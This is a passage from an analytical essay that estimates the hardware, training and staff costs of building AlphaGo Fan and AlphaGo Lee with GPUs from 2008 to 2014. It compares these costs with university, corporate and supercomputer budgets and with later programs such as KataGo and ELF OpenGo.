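The CPUs for the match version cost about $250,000 in every row, so by 2014 they would have been two-thirds of the total cost. The CPU estimate is weak because DeepMind always added CPUs and GPUs together in its larger tests, so it is unknown how far a team could have cut the rollouts. A core from 2008 would also have run them more slowly than one from 2015.

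A measurement published in 2014 supports the card counts. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a forerunner of AlphaGo's policy network with 630 million connections. The network evaluated 128 positions in 0.15 seconds on a GTX Titan Black, which works out to 1.08 TFLOP/s, or 21% of the card's peak. The table's figure for the GTX 680, a card of the same generation, is an assumed 20%.

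But their program also had high latency, which utilization does not measure. Smaller batches took almost as long as a batch of 128, so every evaluation came back about 0.15 seconds after the search requested it. In a match, that code would have produced enough evaluations per second, but the search would have been using outdated information. DeepMind had fixed this by 2015.

Slow cards have the same drawback even with good code. A GTX 280 would take about 30 milliseconds to process one position, compared with 9 for a GTX 580 and 4.5 for a GTX 680. To keep up with DeepMind's GPUs, 1,100 of the 2008 cards would have to work on 1,100 positions at once, and the search would have to choose each position before knowing the results of the others. AlphaGo's search discourages its threads from following the same line by temporarily counting every unfinished rollout as three lost games. With a thousand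 positions in progress, this would push much of the search towards worse moves. The 2008 version would therefore probably have been rated below 3,140, while the 2012 version should have been about as strong as DeepMind's.

A team that had just trained AlphaGo would already have owned much of this hardware. The 103 GTX 580s that could train it in a month are equivalent to 56 of DeepMind's GPUs. With around 70 more PCs for the rollouts, the system would have played at close to the strength of the 64-GPU version, which was rated slightly above Fan Hui.

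Renting is much better suited to a match than to training. The full version would have needed 250 of Amazon's first GPU machines, which rented for $2.10 an hour each in late 2010, or $525 an hour in total. Five four-hour games would have cost $10,500, and keeping the machines for five full days would have cost $63,000. Each machine also had eight CPU cores, more than enough for the rollouts. With the machines of late 2013, the same 20 hours would have cost about $2,200. Getting all the machines at once would have been difficult, and a team would also have wanted many more hours for test games.

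### Thinking longer instead

The ratings in DeepMind's scaling tests come from games played at two seconds a move. In the formal games against Fan Hui, each side had an hour, or about 48 seconds a move in a 150-move game. At that pace, the eight-GPU machine would have used 384 GPU-seconds per move, slightly more than the 352 that the 176-GPU version used in the tests.

Experiments by Maddison and colleagues give a rough idea of how much extra thinking time improves play. Their network combined with a search won 68% of games against the network alone when the search used 10,000 rollouts a move, and 87% when it used 100,000. This tenfold increase added about 200 Elo points. At that rate, going from two seconds a move to 48 would raise the eight-GPU machine's rating from 2,890 to nearly 3,170.

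That is likely too optimistic. Their program had no value network, and gains from search tend to shrink as the search gets longer. In the informal games of the Fan Hui match, which allowed about 30 seconds a move, the 176-GPU version had 15 times as long as in the scaling tests and still lost two of five to Fan Hui, who was also short of time. Five games are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the extra time added hundreds of points against a human.

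There is also a limit to how much time a team could ask for. The longest Japanese title matches give each player eight hours, spread over two days. With eight hours instead of one, about 41 GTX 580s could have done the work of 325, and about 140 GTX 280s the work of 1,100. The human would also have had eight hours and would have had to agree to the longer match, and Fan Hui chose the time controls for his.

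### AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs

Press reports during the Lee Sedol match gave the wrong hardware. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*, written after the first game, credits the win to 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Those figures came from DeepMind's January 2016 paper, which describes an earlier version, AlphaGo Fan. Two months after the match, *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) revealed that AlphaGo had run on TPUs. The 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues gives the number as 48.

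Google later published the chip's speed on AlphaGo's own network. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of six networks under code names and mentions that one of the two convolutional networks is AlphaGo. This must be CNN0, because the other has 13 pooling layers, which AlphaGo's networks lack. CNN0 also uses each weight 2,888 times per batch of eight positions, or 361 times per position, once for every point on a Go board.

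The TPU has 65,536 units that each multiply and add 8-bit integers, for a peak of 92 trillion operations a second. Most of the six networks left the units idle while weights arrived from memory, but AlphaGo's network uses each weight so often that it reached 86 trillion. Including the time to communicate with the host computer, one TPU ran this network 25.4 times as fast as one of the two processors on a K80, the Tesla card of November 2014. Forty-eight TPUs therefore match about 1,220 of those processors, or 610 cards, which would have cost around $3 million at an assumed $5,000 each. The cards would have filled 153 servers and drawn about 150 kW when busy, compared with under 5 kW for the TPUs in 12 servers.

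In the match, however, AlphaGo Lee seems to have used only a fraction of that speed. Its 100,000 positions a second needed 490 to 980 TFLOP/s, depending on whether each went through one network or both, while the benchmark speed would give over 4,000. Working from the match speed, and leaving out the CPUs, whose number DeepMind never published, gives these replacements:

| Year | Card | Cards to replace the 48 TPUs | Cost in 2024 dollars |
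|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | GTX 280 | 5,200 to 10,500 | $10 million to $21 million |
| 2010 | GTX 580 | 1,600 to 3,100 | $2.7 million to $5.4 million |
| 2012 | GTX 680 | 790 to 1,600 | $1.3 million to $2.6 million |
| 2014 | GTX 980 | 360 to 710 | $590,000 to $1.2 million |

Only the last two rows look practical, and even those are doubtful. The largest version DeepMind tested for the 2016 paper had 280 GPUs and was barely better than the one with 176. Nothing published shows that a search spread over 700 cards would play as well as one spread over 48 much faster chips. Renting would have been possible in principle from late 2013, at $530 to $1,060 an hour, but it would have required 800 to 1,600 machines at once.

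Better networks would have reached the same strength with less computation in the match. According to Okun, AlphaGo Master used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation during play and was about three stones stronger. But this moves the cost to training, because Master's training took at least 50 times as many operations as the middle estimate for AlphaGo Lee's.

Google's power figures also hint at which GPU played Fan Hui. A chart by Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, shows the rated power as over 40,000 watts for the 176 GPUs and about 10,000 for the 48 TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues rate a server with four TPUs at 861 watts, so 12 of them come to 10,300. They rate a server with eight K80 processors at 1,838 watts, and 22 of those, holding 176 processors, come to 40,400. If the GPUs were K80s, running at the reduced clock speed that Google used in its data centres, then 580 GFLOP/s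 was 21% of their peak, which is ordinary for the software of the time. (A K40 is rated at 235 watts, and 176 of them would come to 41,400, so this is a clue and not proof.)

### What other Go programs ran on

The best programs before AlphaGo used ordinary processors. In DeepMind's tournament, the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen ran on 32 and 8 CPUs, without GPUs, and were rated 1,929 and 1,888. Judging by AlphaGo, which was rated only 1,457 on 48 CPUs with both networks switched off, more computing would not have helped them much.

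In August 2008, a program called MoGo, running on the Dutch national supercomputer Huygens, beat the professional Kim Myungwan with a nine-stone handicap, starting with nine stones on the board. It won by 1.5 points, according to GameSpot's *Pro go player beaten by AI*. The Technium (2008) reported that Kim won their two other games and judged the program to be a 2- or 3-dan player. The Mogo Team explained afterwards that it had used 25 of the machine's 104 nodes, which gave it 800 cores at 4.7 GHz and a peak of nearly 15 TFLOP/s. Each node built two search trees, and the nodes exchanged what they had found every 350 milliseconds.

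Those 800 cores could have run AlphaGo. At the 17% utilization OpenAI usually assumes for CPUs, they would have done about 2.6 TFLOP/s of useful work, matching four of DeepMind's GPUs, and the rollouts would have needed only 48 of the cores. The four-GPU version of AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2,850, 58 points below Fan Hui's. Each node would have taken about 27 milliseconds to evaluate a position, so the search would have been a little worse than DeepMind's at the same number of evaluations.

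MoGo's team lacked a trained network. Six years later, a network by Maddison and colleagues won 46% of its games against MoGo. The network chose its moves on a single graphics card without search, while MoGo played 100,000 rollouts a move.

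## The cost of a whole project and the budgets that could cover it

Building AlphaGo Fan from scratch in 2010 would have cost a company about $5.8 million in 2024 dollars, including about $5 million in pay. A university group of five could have built a version that played about as well as Fan Hui for around $840,000. Later hardware lowers these totals much less than it lowers the price of a single training run, because most of the money goes to pay.

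### Experiments as a multiple of the final run

Cottier and colleagues estimated that a whole project takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, with a median of 2.2, based on a handful of language-model projects. The smaller published versions of GPT-3 took at least 14% as much computing as the main run. BLOOM's developers used about 63% of their computing on smaller models, so the total was 2.7 times the final run. The developers of OPT-175B put their total at roughly twice the largest run, and an estimate for Meta as a whole implies a multiple of 1.5. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final runs of released models, which suggests a higher multiple for a company exploring many ideas at once.

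AlphaGo was probably near the top of the range. Besides the match network, DeepMind reported results for six variants. Three had 128, 256 and 384 filters, and the other three had 192 filters but received only the first 4, 12 or 20 of the 48 input planes. If all six trained for the same 340 million steps as the match network, they took about 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly five times as much as the whole final run, and the 384-filter network accounts for over 40% of that. The multiple would then be about 6, not counting failed runs or test games. But 50 GPUs at the speed DeepMind reached would have needed about 190 days for these variants alone, so some probably had shorter runs. The estimates below use a multiple of 4.

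The multiple matters much less to a team that owns its machines than to one that rents. The 103 GTX 580s that could finish AlphaGo Fan's training in a month could do four times as much work in four months, for the same purchase price and a total of about $20,000 in electricity. On Amazon's 2010 machines, four times the work would raise the rental bill from $170,000 to $680,000.

### What Go networks cost to train before AlphaGo

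A team could have tested AlphaGo's main idea, that a convolutional network can learn to predict expert moves, for a few thousand dollars, and several groups did so before 2015.

*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) describes a 2008 attempt by Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair to predict expert moves. Their typical network had a layer of fifteen 7 × 7 filters followed by a layer with a single 5 × 5 filter. It picked the expert's move about 34% of the time, and averaging several networks raised this to 37%. Even with eight input planes, a network of that shape needs only about 2.3 million multiply-adds per position, a six-hundredth of what AlphaGo's policy network needs. A quad-core processor doing 10 GFLOP/s could have trained it on 150 million positions in two or three days.

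Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, trained an eight-layer network on one GTX 780, a gaming card from 2013. Training took about four days, and the network predicted 44.4% of moves in games from the KGS server and 41.1% in professional games. The layer sizes imply 159 million multiply-adds per position, so ten passes through 14.7 million positions come to 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. The card therefore achieved about 400 GFLOP/s, a tenth of its peak. At the utilization assumed for 2008, a single GTX 280 would have needed 17 days for the same training.

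Clark and Storkey were "limited primarily by running time", and almost every increase in depth or number of filters improved accuracy. Training on all the reflections of each position would have taken almost a month, so they built the symmetry into the weights instead. They also trained eight medium-sized networks, for about a day each, to see which design choices helped. The final runs took eight days in total, four for each of the two sets of games, so the experiments roughly doubled the total computing. That is close to Cottier and colleagues' median for the ratio of total computing to final-run computing.

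Maddison and colleagues went much further in the same month. They trained on 50 GPUs, and their 12-layer network predicted 55.2% of moves, a little above the 52% that a strong amateur managed on a sample of the same positions. They report 25 passes through 27.4 million positions, followed by three more on a single GPU. At 630 million multiply-adds per position, that is 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP. (Their wording could also mean 25 passes on each of the 50 GPUs. That would be 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, more than AlphaGo Fan's entire training, so it is unlikely.)

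| Network | Hardware | Training time | Training FLOP | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Nair, 2008 | Not published here; one CPU would do | 2 to 3 days (estimate) | 2 × 10^15 (estimate) | 34% |
| Clark and Storkey, 2014 | One GTX 780 | 4 days | 1.4 × 10^17 | 44.4% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 2014 | 50 GPUs | 1 to 2 days, plus up to a week on one GPU (estimate) | 2.9 × 10^18 | 55.2% |
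| AlphaGo Fan's supervised stage, 2015 | 50 GPUs | 3 weeks | 4.6 × 10^19 | about 55% |

AlphaGo Fan's supervised stage took 16 times as many operations as the 2014 network for about the same accuracy. The comparison slightly favors the earlier network, because Maddison and colleagues also gave it the rank of the player about to move. A PC with four GTX 580s cost about $4,000 in 2010 and could have trained the 2014 network in under a month. A six-layer version needed about half the operations and still predicted 51.2% of moves. It beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 84% of games, compared with 97% for the full network.

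A project that stopped at this stage and added a search would have had the strongest Go program of its time. Without its value network, AlphaGo on one machine was rated almost 500 points above the best commercial program. That version needed neither the reinforcement learning nor the 30 million self-play games.

### Pay

The 2016 paper on AlphaGo has 20 authors, but they did not all work on it full time. Cottier and colleagues assumed that, for most of the language models they studied, each listed contributor spent 5% to 80% of a working year on the project, with a median of 20%. They estimated total pay at $330,000 a year per full-time researcher in 2023, with a range of $210,000 to $690,000. Much of that is company shares, and salary, taxes and benefits alone come to about $200,000.

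DeepMind published its first Go network in December 2014 and beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The table is based on an assumed project length of 18 months, which allows for work before the first publication.

| Average time per person | Person-years | Pay without shares | Pay with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |
| 50% | 15 | $3.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 100% | 30 | $6.0 million | $9.9 million |

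The estimate used here for a company is $5 million, from the middle row with shares. It is probably too high for the years before 2015, when fewer companies were competing for people who could train neural networks.

A university pays much less. If five doctoral students and postdocs work for two years, and each costs $80,000 a year in 2024 dollars, including overheads, the total is $800,000. The $80,000 is an assumption, and a university in an expensive city could easily pay 50% more.

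### Two versions of the project

The company version below pays for enough hardware to match the 176 GPUs AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, and the same cards are also used for the training and the experiments. The university version pays only for the equivalent of the eight-GPU machine, which was rated 18 points below Fan Hui.

| Year | Company: hardware | Company: total | University: hardware | University: total |
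|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $2.4 million | $7.4 million | $109,000 | $910,000 |
| 2010 | $820,000 | $5.8 million | $36,000 | $840,000 |
| 2012 | $520,000 | $5.5 million | $23,000 | $820,000 |
| 2014 | $360,000 | $5.4 million | $16,000 | $820,000 |

Hardware falls from a third of the company's total cost in 2008 to 7% in 2014. Staff pay therefore takes a much larger share than in the language models that Cottier and colleagues studied, even though they counted only the hardware value each project used up. AlphaGo Fan had about as many authors as GPT-3 had contributors (25), but needed far less computing.

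The university's problem is time, because its small cluster needs about seven months for one pass through the training in any of these years and would need more than two years for four times as much training. Buying twice as many cards would fix this for no more than $36,000 in 2010.

For AlphaGo Lee, the largest cost after pay is the hardware to match its 48 TPUs, and the range for that cost is wide. Pay for the same half-time team over two years is $6.6 million. The total is $9 million to $12 million in 2010, $8 million to $9 million in 2012 and $7 million to $8 million in 2014. The large uncertainty about AlphaGo Lee's training compute adds little to these totals, because a team that had bought the cards for the match in 2010 or 2012 could have completed even the high estimate of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on them in about seven months.

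### Working without the recipe

These totals assume a team about as efficient as DeepMind's. A team in 2010 would have had less to build on, since nobody had yet shown that deep networks could predict expert moves in Go. Some of its ideas would also have failed.

DeepMind's first value network failed because it memorised the human games. A training run of that size takes around 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 500 GPU-days on GTX 580s, which would cost a team that owns the cards roughly $1,600 in depreciation and electricity. Another setback took little computing to discover, though someone had to think of the test. The policy network that had improved through self-play was the stronger player, but it guided the search worse than the one that only imitated humans.

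Not knowing the recipe would mostly have added to the salary bill. If the project had taken three years instead of 18 months, salaries at the company would have gone from $5 million to $10 million, which is more than the hardware cost in any year from 2008 onwards.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt a strong Go program in 2026, had a published method to follow but still took wrong turns. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, he describes recording his experiments as a tree, including those with failed or mixed results. In one branch, which he abandoned, he tried to improve old game records by running new searches on their positions. AI coding assistants ran most of his experiments, but he says they were bad at noticing when a line of work was not worth continuing.

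### Working with later knowledge

Training can be expensive even when the method is already published. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero, became superhuman after nine days of training on 2,000 GPUs. The full run took 16 days. An earlier prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. DeepMind's papers had left several settings ambiguous, so the Facebook team had to determine them by experiment.

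The GPUs were V100s, NVIDIA data-centre cards from 2017. At the 2018 price of $11,458 each that Cottier and colleagues list, the 2,000 cards would cost $23 million, or about $48 million with servers and network. The run used up only around $560,000 of that value.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo, an open-source program, surpassed the final ELF OpenGo network with about 27 V100s in 19 days. That is 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo and 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero. Several changes made the difference:

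- KataGo searches deeply on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest. The program gets more finished games for the value prediction, which learns slowly because each game has only one result, and still gets enough careful searches to improve its choice of moves.
- The network also learns to predict the final score and the owner of every point on the board. When it loses because it misjudged one corner, the training signal points to that corner.
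- Training starts with a small network and moves to larger ones after about 0.75, 1.75 and 7.5 days, so the early games are cheap.

The saving looks smaller when measured in operations. ELF OpenGo's final network was trained on about 17 million self-play games. At 200 moves a game, 1,600 evaluations a move and 16.2 GFLOP per evaluation, those games took 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP. This implies 38 TFLOP/s per card, which is possible only because the V100 has special units for 16-bit arithmetic. If KataGo's cards ran equally fast, its training took about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the middle estimate for AlphaGo Lee.

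KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years of training would have taken about 170 GPU-years on GTX 580s, so a team using its recipe in 2010 would have paid about as much for training as a team copying AlphaGo Lee. KataGo's mini-batch of 256 positions was the largest that fitted on a V100, so the team would also have had to split each batch among many GTX 580s.

The recipe would have saved far more on the match. ELF OpenGo's prototype beat the professionals on a single V100, examining about 80,000 positions in its 50 seconds per move. That takes around 20 TFLOP/s of useful speed, or 63 GTX 580s, which would have cost about $109,000 in total. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's TPUs would have taken 1,600 to 3,100 of the same cards. KataGo's stronger network is the same size as AlphaZero's, so it would have needed similar hardware.

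The figure of 1.4 GPU-years applies only to KataGo's 2019 run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of KataGo's weaknesses, gives 6,730 V100-days for the program's third major run and at least 15,881 for its strongest network at the time. Those totals are 13 and at least 31 times that of the 2019 run.

Jang's rebuild cost even less in dollars. He says on the podcast that work that took DeepMind a team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. On *AutoGo*, the page for his code, Jang reports that his best model wins 77% of its games against KataGo's latest stable release. He gives a preliminary count of 3,000 GPU-hours, and his diagram of the cluster shows four graphics cards. At least two were RTX 6000 Adas, whose peak speed is about 58 times a GTX 580's. At equal utilization, the same work would have taken at least 7,200 GPU-days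 on GTX 580s in 2010, more than twice AlphaGo Fan's final run.

His shortcut would not have been fully available in 2010 either. He advises beginners to start from human games, or from games that an open-source program has played against itself, so that the network can judge finished positions before any searching begins. Human games were available in 2010, but no program then played well enough to provide the self-play games.

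Dropping the search during training may also cut the cost, because that search accounts for most of AlphaGo Lee's estimated computation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a Go program trained without search for five months on modest hardware, starting without human games.

Hindsight would save the most money on staff. David Wu wrote the KataGo paper alone, two people wrote the 2026 paper on training without search, and ELF OpenGo had seven authors. Three researchers who already knew the full method would have been paid about $1 million for a year's work. Including hardware for AlphaGo Fan's full match version, their project would have cost about $1.8 million in 2010, compared with $10.8 million for a team that spent three years working out the method itself.

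### Four budgets

The table shows the first year in which each budget covers the middle estimate, out of 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2014. "Match" means hardware equal to the 176 GPUs or the 48 TPUs.

| Budget | AlphaGo Fan: run | Match | Project | AlphaGo Lee: run | Match | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | 2008 | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 | 2014 | after 2014 |
| Company research group | 2008 | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 | 2014 | 2014 |
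| Corporate showcase | 2008 | 2008 | 2008 | 2008 | 2012 | 2012 |
| National supercomputer centre | 2008 | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 | 2012 | 2012 |

**University lab.** The US National Science Foundation sorted its main computer-science grants by size in these years. Small projects could receive up to $500,000 over three years, and medium projects up to $1.2 million over four (about $1.7 million in 2024 dollars). The table uses the medium grant, which covers the smaller, eight-GPU version of the project from 2008, with money left over, and the full match version from 2010, when hardware and pay together cost $1.6 million. The grant would also cover AlphaGo Lee's training alone in 2010 if the run lasted six months. The whole AlphaGo Lee project would still have been slightly too expensive in 2014, at $1.4 million to $2.0 million against a grant then worth $1.6 million.

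**Company research group.** The best documented spending by such a group is on Google's 1,000-machine deep-learning cluster, which reportedly cost about $1 million, or about $1.4 million in 2024 dollars. The table assumes that the group can spend that much on hardware and already has its researchers on the payroll. It could then have afforded AlphaGo Fan's match hardware in 2010 and AlphaGo Lee's in 2014. In 2012, AlphaGo Lee's would have cost $1.3 million to $2.6 million, so the group could have afforded only the bottom of that range.

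**Corporate showcase.** The closest precedent is IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM's researchers described a core team of about 20 people working for three years, which would have cost about $20 million at the pay assumed here. An IBM consultant put the price of Watson's 90 servers at about $3 million, or $4.2 million in 2024 dollars. The total is more than three times the cost of the AlphaGo Fan project in 2008. Watson's servers reached about 80 TFLOP/s, and at 17% utilization they could have trained AlphaGo Fan in about ten weeks.

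AlphaGo Lee's match hardware would have cost $2.7 million to $5.4 million in 2010, so a budget like Watson's could have covered most of that range. The table lists 2012 because a search spread over thousands of GTX 580s might not have played well. A showcase also needs prize money. IBM put up $1.1 million (about $2.1 million in 2024 dollars) for the 1997 match between its chess computer Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, and Google offered $1 million for the match against Lee Sedol.

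Google later committed far more hardware to Go. *Wired* put the cost of AlphaGo Zero's hardware at $35 million, a figure attributed to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. That could be the price of the machines or the cost of renting them, and Google went on using its TPUs for other work. AlphaGo Lee's share, in proportion to its operations, would be around $220,000, so the $35 million is evidence of what a large company would commit to a Go program but a poor guide to what the 2016 version cost.

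The Dutch national supercomputer Huygens, which ran MoGo in 2008, had a peak speed of about 62 TFLOP/s across all its nodes. At 17% utilization, it would have needed about three months to train AlphaGo Fan, and during that time nobody else could have used it. In a match, the whole machine would have been equivalent to 18 of DeepMind's GPUs.

China's Tianhe-1A, finished in 2010 for about $88 million, was a much better fit because it had 7,168 Tesla M2050 cards. At 20% utilization, 500 of these cards would have matched the GPUs that played Fan Hui. The whole machine could have done the operations in AlphaGo Lee's training in about 16 days, but the learning stages can't use that many cards, so they would have taken longer. AlphaGo Lee's match would have needed 2,400 to 4,800 cards working on one search. On the Titan supercomputer in 2012, the match would have needed only 620 to 1,240 of the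 18,688 cards, for a few hours at a time.
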